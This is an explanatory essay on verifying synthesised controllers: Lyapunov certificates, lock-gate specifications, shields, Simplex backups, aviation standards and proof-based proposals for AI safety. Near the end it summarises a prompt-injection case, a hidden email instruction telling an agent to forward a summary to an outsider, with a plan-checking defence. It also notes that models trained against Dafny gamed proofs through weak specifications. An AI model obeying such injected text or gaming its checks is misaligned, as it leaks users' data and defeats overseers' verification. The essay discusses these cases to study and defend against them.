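A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target. It is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system arrives. Suppose a variable-speed pump halves the distance e between the level and 2.5 at each step. With V = e², each step divides V by 4, so the level approaches 2.5. If a disturbance can add up to 0.1 per step, V is guaranteed to fall only while e exceeds 0.2. V then shows that the level gets arbitrarily close to the band within 0.2 of the target, but not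 that it reaches the target.

For harder systems, the certificate can be a second neural network that engineers train together with the controller. The procedure is much like CEGIS. Each round of training produces a controller and a certificate, a verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, and any such state goes into the training data. Once the verifier finds no violation anywhere, it doesn't matter how the training went, so the trusted base includes the verifier but not the training software.

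The computation needed for verification limits how large these systems can be. One common method calculates bounds on both networks' outputs over a box of states, and splits the box if the bounds are too loose to show whether the conditions hold. Where the conditions hold by a wide margin, a few large boxes are enough, which is the advantage over a uniform grid. Near the edge of the safe region the boxes become small, and their number can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. A controller that steers by camera is even harder to verify, because each image contains thousands of values and the verifier needs a model of which images the camera can produce in each state.

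The proof also usually assumes exact real numbers, but the deployed network calculates with rounded ones. If V falls by only a billionth at some state, a rounding error in the controller's output can make V rise instead, so engineers require V to fall by a minimum amount larger than any rounding error.

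## Deciding whether a synthesised controller may be used

Someone eventually has to accept or refuse the controller, and the word "verified" is too vague a basis for that decision. A usable claim answers five questions:

- Which property does the controller have?
- Which program has it, down to the exact version?
- Under which assumptions about the equipment and the environment?
- Which tool checked it?
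- What evidence supports each assumption?

An unanswered question is a reason to refuse, because every proof has assumptions whether or not anyone has listed them.

### A lock gate, line by line

*Supervisor Synthesis*, by Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, gives a small example from a waterway lock. A motor moves a gate, and a sensor reports whether the water is level on both sides. The controller must not switch the motor on unless the sensor reports equal levels. The synthesised controller has four states, one for each combination of motor and sensor states, and it blocks the "on" command while the levels differ.

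It still allows the motor to run while the levels differ, because the levels can change after the motor has started. An engineer who took the requirement to mean "the gate never moves against a difference in level" would accept a controller that doesn't ensure this. Forbidding the motor from ever running while the levels differ would be worse, because the controller in this kind of model can't stop the sensor reading from changing, and synthesis would have to keep the motor off forever.

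A better design reads the sensor ten times a second and sets the motor afresh each time. Let c be the operator's command, e the reading "equal" and m the signal that runs the motor. The specification is then:

- G (m → (c ∧ e))
- G ((c ∧ e) → m)

The second line rules out a controller that never opens the gate. The program "m := c ∧ e" meets both lines, as anyone can check by trying the four combinations of c and e.

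The owner of the lock cares about water and steel, though, and wants to know that the gate never moves against a difference of more than, say, 10 cm. With invented but plausible numbers, the completed form might look like this:

| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The gate can safely move against a difference of 10 cm | Judged |
| Property | The two formulas express what the lock needs | Judged |
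| Program | The installed file is the one the tool checked | Tested |
| Check | Every run of the program meets both formulas | Proved |
| Tools | The model checker and compiler work correctly | Tested |
| Sensor | It reports "equal" only for differences below 5 cm | Measured |
| Water | The difference grows by at most 1 cm per second | Measured |
| Motor | The gate stops within 1 second of the signal going off | Measured |
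| Wiring | Nothing else can run the motor | Judged |

If the difference passes 5 cm just after a reading, the controller reacts up to 0.1 seconds later and the gate takes another second to stop, so the difference is at most 6.1 cm while the gate is still moving. That is comfortably below 10 cm, but only one of the nine lines supporting this figure is proved.

Each status raises different questions. For a measurement, the question is under what conditions someone took it, since a sensor calibrated in summer may behave differently in ice. For a test, the questions are how many cases it covered and who chose them. For a judgement, they are who made it and whether anyone independent tried to challenge it. The sensor line deserves the most attention here because, if the sensor sticks at "equal", the program still meets both formulas while the gate opens against any difference.

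### Checking the property itself

A controller generated from requirements can be unsafe if the requirements are incomplete. An earlier project generated a controller from a list of requirements for the Princess Marijke complex, a Dutch site with two locks and a flood barrier. Groote and Volk (2025), in *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour*, report that this controller could start engines during an emergency because the list lacked at least one essential safety requirement. Simulation hadn't revealed the omission, and the project learned of it only when Groote and Volk pointed it out.

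They wrote their own model of the controller in 374 lines and model-checked it against 53 separately worded requirements, which exposed several of their own mistakes. Unlike the earlier model, theirs includes broken lights, failed sensors and stuck gates, which made one requirement grow to more than 200 lines.

Some of the behaviour had not been settled. The national standard makes the traffic lights turn red when an operator presses the emergency button, but it was unclear whether they could turn green again before the emergency ended. The experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. Groote and Volk followed the earlier model and let the lights do so, although it felt unnatural to them.

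Before accepting a synthesised controller, it is worth having someone who didn't write the specification restate the requirements and check the controller against them. This restores some of the protection that synthesis removes by deriving the program from the specification.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Suppose the lock controller also counts its cycles in a 16-bit counter. At ten cycles a second, the counter returns to zero after 65,536 cycles, or about 1 hour 49 minutes. Because of a bug, the motor then runs for one cycle regardless of the sensor reading.

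| Evidence | What it entitles one to say | Would it reveal the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random one-minute tests passed | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such runs fail | No, each run ends after 600 cycles |
| Bounded check of 1,000 cycles | No inputs break the property in the first 100 seconds | No |
| Model check of the whole controller | No inputs ever break the property in the model | Yes, if the model has a 16-bit counter |
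| Machine-checked proof | The property holds of the program as the proof describes it | Yes, if the proof describes 16-bit arithmetic |

The first row relies on the 3/n bound and its conditions. Starting every test from a fresh power-up violates one of those conditions, because a lock in service runs for days.

The last two rows, model checking and proof, are more similar than they sound. Model checking takes less human work but covers one finite system, whereas a proof can cover a lock with any number of gates. Neither helps if the counter in the model never overflows but the real one does. For a controller this small, it would be unwise to spend a month on a proof before measuring how fast the water rises.

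### Monitors for broken assumptions

A monitor compares what happens in operation with the assumptions on the form. For the lock, a second sensor on the same gate exposes a stuck reading because the two sensors disagree. The controller can then switch the motor off, which is always safe here.

A monitor can catch violations of safety assumptions, but not of liveness assumptions such as "the bus is available infinitely often". The designer has to replace a liveness assumption with a deadline, such as "at least once every ten seconds". That is a stronger assumption, and someone has to justify it separately.

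### How to synthesise a shield

A shield sits between a controller and its equipment and replaces any output that would lead to a violation. For the real-valued water tank in the previous section, the shield only needs to enforce the rules for when the pump must be on or off. It then makes any pump controller safe, including a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the tank matches its model.

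Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after a step with both red. The method has five steps:

1. Write the properties as an automaton with safe states and an error state.
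2. Solve the safety game, as for the tank, to find the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the inputs. The shield treats any output that leaves this set as a violation, even if the harm would come later.
3. Track what the controller may have intended. If the farm road has green and the controller turns both lights green, the shield can correct this in two ways, and it can't tell which of them the controller "meant". It follows both possibilities until later outputs settle the matter.
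4. Add a counter that lets the shield override the controller for at most k steps after a violation.
5. Solve the resulting game. If the shield can't win, increase k and try again.

The shield enforces the properties for every possible controller, and it doesn't interfere until a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. If the controller makes a second mistake during the k steps of recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the properties but may override correct outputs from then on. For some specifications, no finite k works.

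The traffic-light shield needed 5 memory cells and 41 gates. Bloem and colleagues attached it to a controller with two planted bugs. When the controller switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, the shield inserted one step with both lights red. When the controller left the farm road's light green for an emergency vehicle, the shield turned that light red.

A shield's correction can have side effects. On the AMBA bus, a faulty arbiter started a transfer too early, and the shield enforced the rule by blocking it. The arbiter's internal state still recorded the transfer as in progress, so the arbiter started no other until the blocked transfer would have ended, and the bus lost a transfer.

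In a 2015 prototype, synthesis time grew quickly with the number of properties. Of nine sets of AMBA properties, six took between 0.1 and 242 seconds, and three exceeded an hour. Synthesis happens before deployment, and the finished circuit responds within the same step. Software support has improved since, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes accessible tools for deploying shields as scarce.

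### When no safe action is left

A shield has assumptions too. The mine pump's specification assumes that the high-water and methane alarms never sound together, and when they do, every possible output breaks a rule.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when an assumption fails. They trained agents while the assumption held and evaluated them in a mine where it could fail. One kind of shield stayed fixed and let the agent's action through whenever no action satisfied both rules. The other kind had a monitor. When the monitor detected a broken assumption, the system paused the agent, weakened the specification and synthesised a new shield.

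| Controller | Success in training | Success after the assumption failed | Reward after the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned agent with fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learned agent with repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

"Success" here means meeting the repaired rules, which require pumping only when there is no methane. The repaired shield therefore gave up one of the original guarantees, and a designer who had put the methane rule first from the start would have needed no repair. However, the learned agent earned a better reward than the fixed controller with the same rules.

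Building in the right rule beforehand also worked in a second experiment, which used the Atari game Seaquest. In this experiment, a submarine's oxygen ran out faster than the model assumed. A shield built in advance from the correct oxygen model kept every run safe, as did a shield repaired during play. The average reward was 75.6 with the prebuilt shield and 58.8 with the repaired one, though with large margins of error.

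Repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that it can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. The form should therefore state what the equipment does while a repair is under way. The mine pump should probably switch off, but an aircraft has no equivalent option.

### A simple backup controller

When no single output is safe by itself, the Simplex architecture can switch to a different controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them. The engineer has to verify only the last two.

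The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A robot that moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the check, so the monitor must switch 2.2 metres from the wall. If the floor may be wet and braking only half as strong, that distance rises to 4.2 metres, and the main controller can never drive the robot at full speed any closer to the wall, even on a dry floor.

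*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to recover some of that lost space. As conditions change, the system recalculates the region in which the backup is safe, and it can choose among several backups. The researchers tested it in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

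Such a takeover already works in the F-16 fighter, whose ground collision avoidance system pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This record is evidence for backups in general, but it doesn't show that synthesis can be trusted.

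A backup controller helps less if it shares a fault with the main one. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. The two controllers in a Simplex system should therefore not depend on the same sensor or library. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible, so these systems often have no alternative to a backup.

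### What regulators ask

Aviation has the most detailed rules. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software since 2011, grades software from Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence, including tests traced to requirements. Its supplement DO-333 lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the applicant must describe and justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

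A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. It has five qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. What a tool needs depends on how the applicant uses it. For Level A software:

| Use of the tool | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Synthesis tool whose output nobody verifies | TQL-1 |
| Checker whose results justify skipping other steps as well | TQL-4 |
| Checker that only automates one verification step | TQL-5 |
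| Synthesis tool whose output goes through all the usual verification | None |

TQL-1 requires almost as much evidence about the tool as Level A requires about the aircraft's own software, so checking each controller is usually cheaper than qualifying the tool that produced it.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, leads to the same conclusion. It classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and by how likely the developer is to notice. A synthesis tool without a later check falls into the most demanding of three confidence levels. If an independent model checker examines every controller, the developer can argue for the least demanding level, which requires no qualification.

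The same reasoning applies to code from a language model. It would be hard to produce TQL-1 evidence about how such a model works, so its output has to pass the usual verification. Newer aviation guidance mostly addresses learned components that operate inside the aircraft, rather than tools that write code. *GURU* lists documents from the European and US regulators, and a joint SAE and EUROCAE standard that was still in development in November 2026. These documents place learned components in a process with independent verification.

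### From the laboratory into service

Formally developed control software has been in service for decades. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with safety software that engineers had derived from a specification using the B method, proving each step. But the engineers chose the steps themselves, so this was not automatic synthesis.

The clearest case of automatic synthesis is a rotating bridge over the Wilhelmina Canal in the Netherlands. Engineers closed the bridge to traffic for one night, replaced the original code with generated code and had professional operators run it. The operators noticed no difference, and the controller passed the bridge's acceptance tests. Fokkink and colleagues say the generated code was successfully used for the bridge's "real-life operation", which suggests a more extensive trial than this. One night can't show how the controller would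 cope with years of wear and rare faults.

Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the bridge, has since adopted the method for a narrower purpose. VU Amsterdam's *Wan Fokkink involved in developing methodology for synthesis-based engineering* (March 2025) announced that the method was now an integral part of developing control software for Dutch bridges and locks. According to TNO-ESI's *Successful collaboration with RWS*, the agency uses synthesis and simulation to improve the requirements before it invites bids for renovations, while contractors still write the control software. The agency is considering generating code in the future.

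That division of labour makes sense. The controller generated for a lock near Tilburg had 6 × 10²⁴ states, and 770 million remained even after researchers split it into parts. No one can review that many states, but operators and maintenance staff can watch a simulation and object to what they see.

### Proofs as a safeguard for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems much more capable than today's. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should demand proofs about the code such systems write and the hardware they run on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three components: a model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets that specification.

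In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using the most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, then deploying only the programs. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of what they have learned into such code. This seems plausible for navigation or scheduling, but less so for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, where nobody knows how to write the specification.

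*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes checking an agent's plan before it runs. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise her emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to forward the summary to an outsider. The agent first writes a complete plan without seeing any emails. A tool then checks the plan against a policy, for instance that no email content may flow into a message to an address outside the company, and the plan runs only if it complies.

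Meijer's second example shows how easily such a specification can be too weak. A user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the postcondition requires that neither file exists afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file also meets it. Meijer therefore adds a condition that files not matching the given pattern stay unchanged. As printed, though, this condition is part of the deletion tool's specification, and the plan can give the tool a pattern that matches every text file. The plan still passes unless its own postcondition also protects the other files.

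Critics doubt that the approach can address the harms that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that no available model of the physical world is good enough to support strong guarantees. For example, a proof can show that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list, but not that every other sequence is harmless. The unanswered question about the lights at the Princess Marijke locks suggests that the same difficulty arises in systems much simpler than biological ones.

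Dalrymple and colleagues don't require an exact model, since a cautious one can allow for uncertainty and still bound the probability of harm. This works for the tank, where a few measured limits are enough. For an AI that deals with people, limits wide enough to be true might rule out nearly everything useful it could do.

Another reply is that a specification brings disagreements into the open. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, a February 2026 essay on the website of Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, accepts that formal rules for a medical device or a voting system encode values, and that writing them down doesn't settle whose values they should be. But writing them down does let others inspect them. The essay's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" goes too far, because the models that Tan trained against Dafny gamed proofs by exploiting weak specifications.

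So far, progress has been much faster on proofs, as the recent VeriContest results show, than on specifications of the physical world. In November 2025, Tegmark's group was working on verifying the messaging app Signal. Amazon has used Lean to verify the rules engine of its access-control system, and Microsoft is using it for a cryptographic library. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme, led by Dalrymple, to build the missing tools for the physical world.

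The form at the start of this section is a rough test of which proposals are ready. Someone can fill in every line for the claim "this agent's plan sends no email content outside the company", because the property, the program and most of the assumptions concern software. Nobody can yet fill in the first line for the claim "this agent does no harm".
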